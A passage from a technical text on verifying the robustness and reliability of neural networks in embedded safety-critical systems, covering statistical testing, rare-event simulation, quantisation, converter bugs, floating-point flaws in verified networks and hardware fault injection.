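Researchers publish standard sets of corrupted images to compare networks. ImageNet-C, from 2019, applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to everyday photographs at five levels of severity. Many later benchmarks use the same design. ImageNet-C is now mainly of historical interest for embedded systems, because it shows few of the scenes that a car or aircraft encounters and because developers can train their networks on similar corruptions.

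Arif and colleagues also list several corruption benchmarks for driving. KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C test 3D object detection on corrupted data, and CURE-TSR tests traffic sign recognition. Benchmarks of this type treat an effect such as fog as a single unit, so users have little control over how it interacts with other effects.

### Predicting the effect of combinations

The computation needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of perturbations. Three perturbations, each either absent or at one of five severities, produce 6³ = 216 combinations, and four produce 1,296. For each combination, the tester has to run the network on hundreds or thousands of images.

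TestifAI, the tool that Arif and colleagues developed, runs only the combinations of up to two perturbations and predicts the rest. For three perturbations it works as follows:

1. It tests the network on the original images, on 15 single perturbations and on 75 pairs, which makes 91 tests. It ends a test early if successive batches of 100 images give almost the same accuracy.
2. It uses the results to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether the network will be correct.
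3. The forest estimates the network's accuracy for the 125 combinations of all three perturbations.
4. The engineer can then ask for the average accuracy in any region, such as strong blur with low contrast.

A simpler method would be to multiply accuracies. If the network is correct on 90 per cent of images with altered contrast and on 80 per cent of images at a different scale, its predicted accuracy on images with both changes is 72 per cent. This works only if the two effects are independent. It also counts the network's ordinary mistakes twice. If an object detector is correct on 82 per cent of unaltered images and neither perturbation affects its accuracy, its predicted accuracy with both would still fall to 67 per cent.

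Arif and colleagues tested the tool on five tasks. It reduced the number of network runs from 216,000 to 58,000 on driving images, and from 2.7 million to 458,000 on traffic signs. They report an overall error of less than 7 per cent, but where all three perturbations were at severity 3 or higher, the error in average accuracy reached 10.9 percentage points in the worst case. Predictions were less reliable for traffic signs than for driving images.

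That error is too large for deciding whether a sign reader meets a requirement of, say, 95 per cent. The tool is better suited to finding weak regions with little effort, so that engineers can run the actual tests there. The driving tests also covered only shifts, scale, contrast and brightness, which are much simpler than rain or spray.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose noise makes the small network's two readings vary uniformly over a square centred on (0.5, 0.3) that extends ε = 0.16 in each direction. The network misses the obstacle when x2 is 0.15 or less. Since x2 ranges from 0.14 to 0.46, failures occupy 0.01 of a range of 0.32, and the failure probability is 0.01/0.32, or 3.125 per cent.

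An engineer who did not know this might run 20 random tests. Each has a 96.875 per cent chance of passing, so the probability that all 20 pass is 0.96875²⁰, or about 53 per cent.

The same reasoning gives the number of tests necessary for a claim. If the failure probability is p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, the engineer needs this to be at most 5 per cent:

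(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 3.125 per cent, 95 tests are enough. For p = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000, the engineer needs 29,956 tests without a failure, or about 47,400 tests if one failure is allowed. When p is small, the formula for tests without failures gives roughly 3/p.

A confidence of 95 per cent means that a network with a failure probability of exactly p would pass 5 per cent of the time. A developer who submitted 14 such networks would have about a 51 per cent chance of at least one passing. The test report should therefore state how many versions the developer tried.

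The draft's lack of a minimum sample size matters here too. With a threshold of 1 per cent and 20 tests, the small network would meet the draft's criterion 53 per cent of the time, even though its true failure rate is more than three times the threshold. The committee could easily fix this by requiring a confidence level.

### Rare-event simulation

Random tests are inefficient when failures are rare, because nearly all of them pass. Multilevel splitting reduces the waste by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones. It requires a score that shows how close each input is to causing a failure. For the small network, this score can be y itself:

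1. Draw many random inputs from the square. About half of them give a y of 0.60 or less.
2. Discard the other half and replace them with copies of the inputs that remain.
3. Move each input by small random steps, and reject any step that would take y back above 0.60. The rules for these steps preserve the original noise distribution within the region.
4. About half of the new sample gives a y of 0.44 or less. Repeat the procedure from there.

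The next levels are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.30. Reaching the failure threshold takes five halvings, so the estimate is (1/2)⁵, or 3.125 per cent, which is the exact answer. Estimating a one-in-a-billion failure probability would take about 30 halvings. With plain sampling, the engineer would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied this method to neural networks, keeping the closest tenth of the sample at each level instead of half. They tested it on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already established that 172 were false and 328 true. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about 3 minutes per property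 and missed eight of the false ones.

If a property is true, splitting never reaches a failure, so it would continue forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and treat the failure probability as zero. This does not prove the property, and it could miss a tiny failure region that an attacker might find.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, replace one input at a time and turn the method into a pass-or-fail test. The engineer chooses a critical failure probability and an acceptable risk of passing a network whose failure probability is higher. Setting a much lower critical probability adds little work. With a sample of two inputs and a 1 per cent risk, the maximum number of steps rises from 64 for a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to 167 for 10⁻³⁰. Each step takes several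 dozen runs of the network.

The theory behind the 1 per cent risk assumes that each replacement input is independent of the others, which is only approximately true after a limited number of random moves. Results for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks suggest that this matters. Among 225 combinations of network and property, the test passed all 107 that a formal verifier had proved, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so chance is not a good explanation. Tit and colleagues attribute the errors to their critical probability, 10⁻⁵⁰, which they say was not low enough. But these networks have five inputs, so a cube with that probability would measure only a ten-billionth of the permitted range along each side. It seems at least as likely that the search got stuck.

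The method works on large networks. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, it took about 1,200 to 1,500 runs and about half a minute per photograph. At the smallest of three noise levels, 81 per cent of the photographs passed with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Tit, Furon and Rousset later made the search more efficient by using the network's gradients (*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*).

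All such figures depend on the assumed noise. The small network never fails under uniform noise at ε = 0.14, but it fails about 3.2 per cent of the time under normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation, because normal noise occasionally exceeds 0.14. An engineer who specifies a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore needs very accurate data on the extremes of the sensor's noise, which few sensors come with.

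### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, but it assesses worst-case robustness, as Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and chooses the most common label. A small change to the original input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

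Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most common label with a probability of at least q, where q is more than one half. The label then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the maximum Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values.

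The engineer has to estimate q from a finite sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, q is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for failure-free tests. With σ = 0.25, this gives an R of 0.62. Out of 10,000 such certificates, up to about ten could be false on average.

The method can handle networks that are too large for formal verifiers, but it suits embedded systems poorly. The certificate covers the majority vote, not the original network, so the machine has to run the network many times for each decision. On a microcontroller that needs 0.1 seconds per run, a vote among 100 copies takes 10 seconds. The guarantee is also small for large images. The landing system's camera image has 786,432 values on a scale from 0 to 1. An R of 0.62 spread evenly over the image allows each value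 to change by 0.0007, which is less than a fifth of one brightness step.

### From local estimates to a reliability claim

A failure probability around one input says little about a whole journey. To combine local results, an engineer needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation arises in real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the overall probability of misclassification per input as

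λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. One way to approximate the integral is to divide the domain of use into cells, estimate a failure probability for each, and weight it by how often the machine encounters inputs from that cell.

For the small network, suppose that obstacles appear in three kinds of situation, each with uniform noise at ε = 0.16:

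| Situation | Typical readings | Share of encounters | Failure probability | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near obstacle | (0.8, 0.6) | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Distant obstacle | (0.5, 0.3) | 9% | 3.125% | 0.28% |
| Distant obstacle, dirty second sensor | (0.5, 0.2) | 1% | 34.375% | 0.34% |

The network misses 0.625 per cent of obstacles overall, and more than half of those misses come from the rarest situation. A test set with equal numbers of each situation would give a failure rate of 12.5 per cent, 20 times the actual rate. Leaving dirty sensors out of the test set would underestimate the failure rate.

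Dong and colleagues count how many of the network's answers on altered images are correct, rather than how many stay the same, so they need a correct label for every altered image. They reuse the original image's label because earlier work found that images with different correct labels lie much further apart than the usual perturbation radius. Reusing the label is reasonable for small amounts of noise, but not for a change as large as thick fog.

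To find out how low λ has to be, a team of experts first lists ways in which the machine could deviate from its intended behaviour. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, and work back from a tolerable accident rate to a limit for the network. Only dangerous mistakes should count towards that limit, such as reading a red traffic light as green. Reading a green light as red mostly causes delay.

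Zhao, who also worked on this method, still calls it an open research question how to rigorously turn network-level results into system-level claims. For cameras, a major difficulty is estimating the operational profile, a distribution over an enormous number of possible images, from a limited set of recordings.

### Are the tests independent and representative?

The formula for the number of tests assumes that they are independent. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so if the network handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next one too. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 29,956 of them in less than 17 minutes, but one faultless drive of that length would not be enough evidence that a detector fails on fewer than one image in 10,000.

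A more accurate count treats each scene as one test. If a scene lasts about 10 seconds, the drive contains 100 scenes, and the engineer can claim only that the network fails in fewer than 3 per cent of scenes. To show a rate below one scene in 10,000, the engineer would need about 83 hours of recordings. Even that assumes the scenes are independent, which is doubtful if they all come from one city in one week.

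Engineers can check whether failures are independent by counting how often one directly follows another. If a network fails on 1 per cent of the images in a recording and the failures are independent, about 1 per cent of failures should directly follow another failure. If half of them do, the recording contains far fewer independent tests than images.

Checking that the data is representative is harder. In the example above, raising the share of dirty sensors from 1 to 3 per cent, and reducing the share of near obstacles by the same amount, more than doubles the overall failure probability to 1.3 per cent. An engineer can recalculate this probability for several plausible profiles and use the highest value, but this does not help with situations that are missing from the records.

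If 10,000 independent recorded encounters include no snow-covered obstacle, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence only that such obstacles make up less than 0.03 per cent of encounters. If the network misses all of them, they alone could cause up to three failures per 10,000 encounters. That would exceed a claimed rate of one in 10,000, even if the network handled every encounter in the test set correctly.

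### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical functions, even perfect data would not be enough. Aviation and similar industries have traditionally required failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argue that no practical amount of testing can establish such figures for software. Applying the 95 per cent rule to hours instead of inputs shows why:

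| Claimed limit on failures | Hours without failure | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The first row corresponds to the least demanding safety integrity level in IEC 61508, and the third row to the most demanding. Testing alone can support the first claim, and perhaps the second for a manufacturer with a large fleet, but not the third. Vehicles in service accumulate many more hours, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

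Engineers are unlikely to avoid this problem by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs and found that, even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault necessary to reach the target would take about 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolation is even less convincing for neural networks, because retraining can change the network's behaviour on inputs it previously handled correctly.

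Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the programs fail independently, but showing that they do would take as much testing as before. If three programs vote once a second and each fails on one run in a million, wrong answers would outvote the correct one only about once in 100 million hours, provided the failures are independent. If the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, the probability of failure could be as high as 1 per cent per hour. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than expected if the versions failed independently. Networks that learn from the same images may well fail on the same inputs too.

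Another objection is that computers can run stored images much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this helps slow systems. If a machine makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. A camera network that makes 10 or more decisions a second gains much less.

Rare-event simulation can estimate probabilities of 10⁻¹⁵ with fewer than 2,000 runs because the engineer has chosen the noise distribution and can steer the samples towards failure. This does not contradict the argument above, because no one knows the exact distribution of conditions on real roads. For a real machine, the uncertainty about that distribution would be far larger than 10⁻¹⁵.

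Their conclusion therefore still holds, and faster computers will not change it much. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also describes very high reliability as very difficult to show in this way.

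### Weaker measures in the draft standard

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 also includes several indirect measures that need fewer tests. Curvature analysis measures how sharply the network's output surface bends, on the theory that a simpler surface means a more robust network. The small network shows that this measure can miss differences in robustness. Its output surface is equally flat around (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.151), but no drift below 0.15 changes the answer at the first point, while a drift of 0.002 can change it at the second.

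Separability metrics estimate how far an input can move before the decision changes. One method samples the output's slope at points near the input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope. For the small network, this gives the correct limit of 0.15, because the output is 0.3 above the threshold and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of drift. In a deep network, the samples can miss the steepest places. Webb and colleagues report that such estimates are often demonstrably wrong, because they exceed the distance to a known adversarial input.

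The draft recommends using curvature and separability only to compare models, not as absolute measures of robustness. This is sensible, but even comparisons may mislead. A rounding step like the one that made FGSM fail would also make nearly all the sampled slopes zero, so the estimated safe distance would become unlimited. The rounded network would then appear more robust than the original, even though it has nearly the same weaknesses.

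The draft does not place this restriction on Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible labels. It suggests that lower entropy indicates greater robustness. Suppose the small network converts y into a probability of an obstacle with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−k(y − 0.3))). At y = 0.6, setting k = 1 gives a probability of 57 per cent and an entropy of 0.98 bits, while k = 10 gives 95 per cent and 0.28 bits. If the machine reports an obstacle whenever the probability exceeds 50 per cent, both versions make the same decision for every input, so they are equally robust. A developer could therefore keep lowering the entropy by raising k without making the machine any safer.

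Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much its output varies. At the input (0.5, 0.3), the small network's output changes from 0.6 to −0.2 without h1 and to 0.8 without h2. The proof showed that the intact network tolerates any drift below 0.15, but this wide variation suggests that the network is fragile.

The draft groups entropy and dropout with methods that estimate a failure probability and compare it with a critical value, but neither produces such a probability. Both may be more useful as warnings during operation. A machine could hand over control when its network's output is highly uncertain, if tests have shown that high uncertainty usually accompanies mistakes. Dropout needs several runs per estimate, so a microcontroller that takes 0.1 seconds per run would need one second for ten runs, which may be too late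 for the handover.

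## Tests of the network on its target hardware

All the results so far for the small network assume exact arithmetic. A real chip rounds numbers, and developers usually compress a network and convert it for the chip before installing it. Any of these changes can alter the network's outputs, so a proof or a failure rate for the trained network may not hold for the installed version. The chip can also malfunction, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in its memory.

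### From trained model to chip

Developers first make the network smaller. Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little. Quantisation replaces each number x with a whole number q = round(x/s), where s is the step size. With 8 bits, q can range from −128 to 127, so a step of 1/128 covers values from −1 to just under 1. The chip replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. These 8-bit numbers use a quarter of the memory of the 32-bit numbers common in training, and simple chips can multiply them faster.

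Developers train networks in a software framework such as PyTorch, but small devices often need a different one, such as TensorFlow Lite, so a converter then rewrites the network in the new format. Finally, a compiler turns the network into instructions for the chip and may merge or reorder operations to make it run faster.

Rounding alone can invalidate a proof of robustness that assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose the small network's readings can drift by up to ε = 0.149 around (0.5, 0.3). The lowest exact y is 2·(0.3 − 0.149) = 0.302, so the network provably reports the obstacle. But if the chip rounds each reading to the nearest multiple of 1/128, an x2 that has drifted to 0.151 becomes 19/128, or about 0.1484. Then y is about 0.2969, and the network misses the obstacle.

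### Rounding can help or hurt

The same calculation with other step sizes shows that quantisation can also make the network more robust. The last column gives the share of obstacles that the network misses under the uniform noise from the previous section, with ε = 0.16:

| Step size | Lowest x2 at which the network reports the obstacle | Drift it tolerates | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | just above 0.1500 | 0.1500 | 3.1% |
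| 1/256 | 0.1504 | 0.1496 | 3.2% |
| 1/128 | 0.1523 | 0.1477 | 3.9% |
| 1/64 | 0.1484 | 0.1516 | 2.6% |
| 1/16 | 0.1563 | 0.1438 | 5.1% |

The exact network reports an obstacle only when x2 is above 0.15. With steps of 1/64, a reading of 0.149 rounds up to 0.1563, so the network reports an obstacle that the exact version would miss. With steps of 1/128, a reading of 0.151 rounds down to 0.1484, so the network misses an obstacle that the exact version would report. The coarser step does better here only because of where the threshold falls between two multiples, and a different threshold could reverse the order.

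In a deep network, rounding can erase a small disturbance before it reaches the next layer, but every layer also adds rounding errors, which later layers may amplify. An engineer therefore has to test the quantised network itself. Because rounding masks the gradient, a failed gradient-based attack on this network is weak evidence that it is robust.

Random tests can miss the change. Under the noise in the table, the exact version and the version with steps of 1/128 disagree on only 0.73 per cent of readings, so an engineer would need 408 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disagreement. An engineer who tested only readings of x2 between 0.145 and 0.155 would find one after about four tests on average.

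Pruning can also cause false alarms while appearing to improve robustness. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes a method that runs the network on clean inputs and removes the least active neurons. At (0.5, 0.3), h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0.2, so this method would remove h2 and leave y = x1 + x2. The pruned network then tolerates any drift below 0.25, which looks like a large improvement. But at (0.5, 0), where the original output is 0, the pruned network outputs 0.5 and reports an obstacle. A developer who measured robustness only around the obstacle would miss the false alarms.

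TR 5469 recommends analysing the risk of lost performance after any such compression. It also states that knowledge distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a large one, smooths the gradients and so gives "gradient masking protection" against attacks. This claim deserves scepticism, because masked gradients mostly make failures harder to find, as the broken defences in the section on adversarial testing showed.

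### Faulty converters and compilers

Rounding errors have a known maximum size, but a mistake in a converter can have any effect. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) tested three widely used image classifiers by converting them between four frameworks. Some of the converted networks crashed, and others labelled images differently from the originals. The largest difference was 100 per cent of labels according to the preprint and 72 per cent according to the conference abstract, either of which would make a network useless.

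*FetaFix*, by the same research group (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023), reports that the group's repair tool fixed 462 of the 755 conversion faults it detected, and repaired or improved 14 of 15 faulty conversions. The tool left 293 faults unfixed, so a repaired network still needs testing.

Most conversions seem to go well. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports negligible changes in accuracy after conversion to two common formats, ONNX and Apple's CoreML. Most of the converted networks gave exactly the same labels as the originals, but two image classifiers gave many different labels after conversion to CoreML. Measuring accuracy alone can miss such changes. If a conversion corrects 20 wrong labels in 1,000 and spoils 20 correct ones, accuracy stays the same even though 40 labels have changed.

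Engineers can often find the cause by comparing the two versions layer by layer. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) describes a network that was converted from TensorFlow to another framework, CNTK. The converted network's outputs drifted further from the original's at each layer, and the label for one image changed from 0 to 8.

Compilers can also have bugs. *NNSmith* (2022) presents a program that generates random valid networks, compiles them and compares their results with PyTorch's. It found 72 new bugs in three compilers and in PyTorch's export tool, and developers had fixed 51 of them by the time of publication. Fifty-five of the bugs caused crashes, which a developer would notice, while the other 17 produced different results without crashing. Most of the fixed bugs in the compilers' transformations were in code meant to make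 networks faster.

Some mistakes show up on any device. In *Exploring Robustness of Image Recognition Models on Hardware Accelerators*, Louloudakis and co-authors deliberately altered the layers, number types and inputs of image classifiers. These changes caused crashes or affected performance by up to 99.8 per cent, consistently across devices. Engineers can therefore catch many such mistakes on a development board before the final hardware exists.

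The basic check is a back-to-back test, in which engineers run the same inputs through the trained network and the version on the chip and compare the outputs. If no label changes across about 30,000 independent inputs, the rule from the previous section gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one label in 10,000 changes. Engineers should also record the largest difference in the scores and the time each run takes, since compiler options sometimes slow a network down.

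### Wrong answers from verified networks

A back-to-back test covers only the inputs that the engineer tries, while a proof covers all possible inputs. However, the proof holds only for the arithmetic that the verifier models. Most verifiers model exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, the rounding error of a number just below 1 is at most 0.00000003, which is more than 100,000 times smaller than the largest error with steps of 1/128.

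Even errors of this size can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, worked with an exact verifier called MIPVerify and two small image classifiers. Their search had three steps:

1. Take an image for which the verifier has proved robustness, and dim it until the proof only just succeeds. Dimming it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
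2. Use the verifier to find the permitted altered image that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image until the network, running on an actual computer, gives a wrong label.

They tested this on 64 images, each with five implementations of the same network on ordinary processors and graphics cards. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a wrong answer that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest implementation, which also rounds the most, accounted for 32 of the 82.

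These figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary images would fail, because Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of a proof. They do show that an exact verifier gives no protection there. A less precise verifier did better on the dimmed handwritten digits. Its looser bounds left a safety margin, so it proved none of them robust, although it proved 29 of the 32 originals robust. But Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which this verifier gave an incorrect result.

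Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums in networks that read handwritten digits. The result of each sum depends on how the computer calculates it. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format has no room for the extra 1, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Each network checks the result of its sum and misbehaves under one kind of arithmetic. One network was 98.11 per cent accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent on the same graphics card when the team processed ten images at a time instead of one.

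The team then ran ten verifier set-ups on these networks, including versions of β-CROWN, which the winner of the 2026 verification competition builds on. All ten missed both the network that depended on the number format and the one with the best-hidden dependence on order. Four detected an intermediate version of the order-dependent network, and all ten detected the easiest version.

Szász and his co-authors built these networks to fail, so there is no reason to expect the same behaviour from a network trained without that intent. In the network where the failure was best hidden, it did not appear in any of the eight computing environments they tried. The result matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust, because a proof of robustness would not reveal a failure built in on purpose.

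Embedded systems have an advantage here because a microcontroller can run the same instructions in the same order every time, while a graphics card may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. According to Szász and colleagues, bounds on the output are sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows the actual order of operations, number format and rounding rules.

### Proofs about the version on the chip

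An engineer can extend an ordinary proof to the chip by adding an allowance for rounding. If the output is a margin m above the threshold, can fall by at most L for each unit of drift, and can be wrong by at most e because of rounding, the network is safe for any drift below

ε = (m − e) / L

For the small network at (0.5, 0.3), m is 0.3 and L is 2. Steps of 1/128 can change each reading by up to 0.0039 and therefore y by up to 0.0078. The formula guarantees the answer for any drift below 0.1461, which is slightly less than the true limit of 0.1477. L is called a Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) applies this kind of bound to floating-point computation. In a large network, both L and e may be overestimates, so the formula may not guarantee the answer for any drift.

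Quantisation can make an exact proof easier, because adding and multiplying whole numbers involves no rounding if the chip has enough bits for the results. The verifier and the chip can then perform the same calculation. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach and note that verification is sound and complete for binarised networks, whose weights and activations have only two possible values. The search can still be slow, as it was for the mostly binarised traffic sign networks in the 2026 competition.

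For the small network, an engineer can test every possible pair of rounded readings. At ε = 0.149, each reading can round to 39 different multiples of 1/128, which gives 1,521 pairs. The network misses the obstacle for 39 of them, all with x2 = 19/128. The engineer can run this test on the chip itself, with the final compiled program, which makes the result as good as a proof for that chip.

Exhaustive testing is still feasible for a few more inputs. Five inputs with 256 levels each have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a computer that tests a million per second would finish in 13 days. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for images because they have too many pixels.

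Other tools analyse the program that implements the network. One of them, QNNVerifier, cited in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses model checking, which turns the program into logical conditions for an SMT solver. The analysis can include overflow and the exact number format. But if the tool analyses the source code, that code is compiled after the analysis, and the compiler bugs found with NNSmith could still change the result.

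### Flipping every bit

Hardware sometimes fails to execute its instructions correctly. Neutrons from cosmic rays, dips in the supply voltage and electromagnetic interference can briefly disturb a chip. Engineers call the resulting mistakes soft errors because the chip is undamaged. Worn or badly made parts can also cause permanent faults, such as a bit stuck at zero.

Testing every physical cause is impossible, so engineers use fault models. TR 5469 defines these as simplified abstractions of the real effects that cause errors. A common fault model is a single flipped bit in one weight. In software fault injection, a program flips the bit, runs the network and records the outcome. The flip may be harmless, or it may cause a crash or an impossible value that other software can detect. The most dangerous outcome is a silent error, in which the network returns a plausible but wrong answer.

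The small network has six weights, four that multiply the inputs and two that multiply h1 and h2. Each is +1 or −1, and together they occupy 192 bits in single precision. Flipping each bit in turn, with the input at (0.5, 0.3), makes the network miss the obstacle in 23 cases, or 12 per cent. Three other flips make y infinite, which counts as a correct report at this input but would cause false alarms when there is no obstacle.

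A single-precision number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 bits for its remaining digits. All 23 misses come from flips in the 54 sign and exponent bits. None of the 138 flips in the remaining digits causes a miss, because they raise the size of a weight by half at most. The position of the weight also matters. In the last layer, eight bits of the weight that multiplies h1 cause a miss when flipped, compared with one bit of the weight that multiplies h2, because losing h1 removes the evidence of an obstacle.

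If the weights are stored in 8 bits, with the whole numbers 127 and −127 representing +1 and −1, only 5 of the 48 bits are dangerous and no flip can produce infinity. The share of dangerous bits, 10 per cent, is nearly as high as before, but the network has far fewer bits that can flip. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the 8-bit version would miss the obstacle less than a quarter as often. Quantisation can therefore protect against hardware faults even when it slightly weakens the network against drift.

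In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) review earlier simulations of large networks in which flips in the high exponent bits caused disproportionately large errors, and in which one flip among the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's answers almost random. They also mention tests on reconfigurable chips at reduced supply voltage, in which some layers were more sensitive than others. Engineers should therefore measure each layer's sensitivity instead of assuming that one rule fits every network.

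### Electromagnetic pulses on a Neural Compute Stick

Flipping weights in software does not test most of the chip. To test real hardware, Kučerák and his co-authors removed the case from an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small USB device that runs neural networks for cameras and robots. They placed a coil one millimetre wide just above the chip and fired a single 160-nanosecond pulse to disturb it.

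An exploratory search of about 16,000 trials located two sensitive spots. At one of them, the team ran three image classifiers for 256 trials each with a pulse during operation, and another 256 each with a pulse one second before the network started. Each trial used 512 images. The outcomes were:

| Network and time of pulse | No measured effect | Small change in accuracy | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
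|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

The two middle columns show silent errors, in which the device kept returning results with no sign of a fault. These occurred in 487 of the 1,536 trials (32 per cent), and in 61 per cent of the trials where the pulse had any effect.

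In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell from above 70 per cent to below 5 per cent and stayed there until the team reloaded the network. A robot that loads its network once in the morning could act on wrong outputs for the rest of the day. Collapses also followed pulses on an idle device, so checking the network only when it loads is not enough.

The team recorded the full outputs for 22 of these collapses. In 12, the scores hit the largest values the chip can represent and every image received the same label. In the other 10, the scores looked normal, and about 23 per cent of the labels still matched those of the intact network. Software that only checks for impossible values would miss this second kind of collapse.

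These rates do not predict how often a device will fail in use, because the team chose a spot and a voltage at which faults were frequent. When they fired pulses at 2,750 random positions before the network started, only three caused a clear collapse. They tested only one device and ran no control experiment of the same length without pulses. But when they repeated one test on another day, the counts were almost identical, so the effect itself seems reliable.

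The differences between networks are harder to interpret. With VGG-11, the device failed in 40 per cent of the trials while running, twice the rate for the other two networks, but in only 12 per cent while idle, the lowest rate of the three. The pulses were timed only to within milliseconds, so Kučerák and colleagues could not tell which layer each one had hit. The corruption might have been in the weights, the instructions or the settings that control the chip.

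### Simulated faults and particle beams

That uncertainty exposes the main weakness of software fault injection, which is incomplete coverage. An experiment that flips bits only in the weights covers just one of those three possibilities. Kučerák et al. note that such simulations cannot reproduce a corrupted program counter, which makes the chip jump to the wrong instruction, or a disturbance that hits data moving between parts of the chip. These simulations therefore also underestimate how often a device hangs.

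In a particle-beam test, engineers place the chip in a beam of neutrons while it runs the network, and count wrong answers and crashes. The particles strike memory, logic and control circuits, including parts that the manufacturer has never documented.

Neutron beam tests can also measure very low failure rates. If a beam is a billion times as intense as natural neutron radiation, one hour in it corresponds to about 114,000 years of use, so 20 silent errors in ten hours would mean two per billion hours in service. Engineers can calculate this rate because they know how much the beam speeds up radiation faults. Ordinary testing cannot establish rates this low for software mistakes, and nobody knows how to speed it up by making rare traffic scenes appear a billion times as often in their true proportions.

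Software injection can test every bit of a small network, repeat any fault exactly and show which weight caused the mistake. In a beam test, the engineer usually sees a wrong answer without learning which bit flipped. A short session may never hit the few dangerous bits, and a beam does not test for voltage dips or worn parts. Beam time is also expensive. Electromagnetic tests are several orders of magnitude cheaper per pulse than beam tests, according to Kučerák and his co-authors. They can target a particular area of the chip, but they do not give the error rate in normal use.

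Beam testing and software fault injection work best together. An engineer can measure the overall failure rate in a beam, then use fault injection to find the weights that need protection. If the beam produces many more crashes or silent errors than fault injection predicts, the fault model is incomplete.

### Is the vulnerability "low"?

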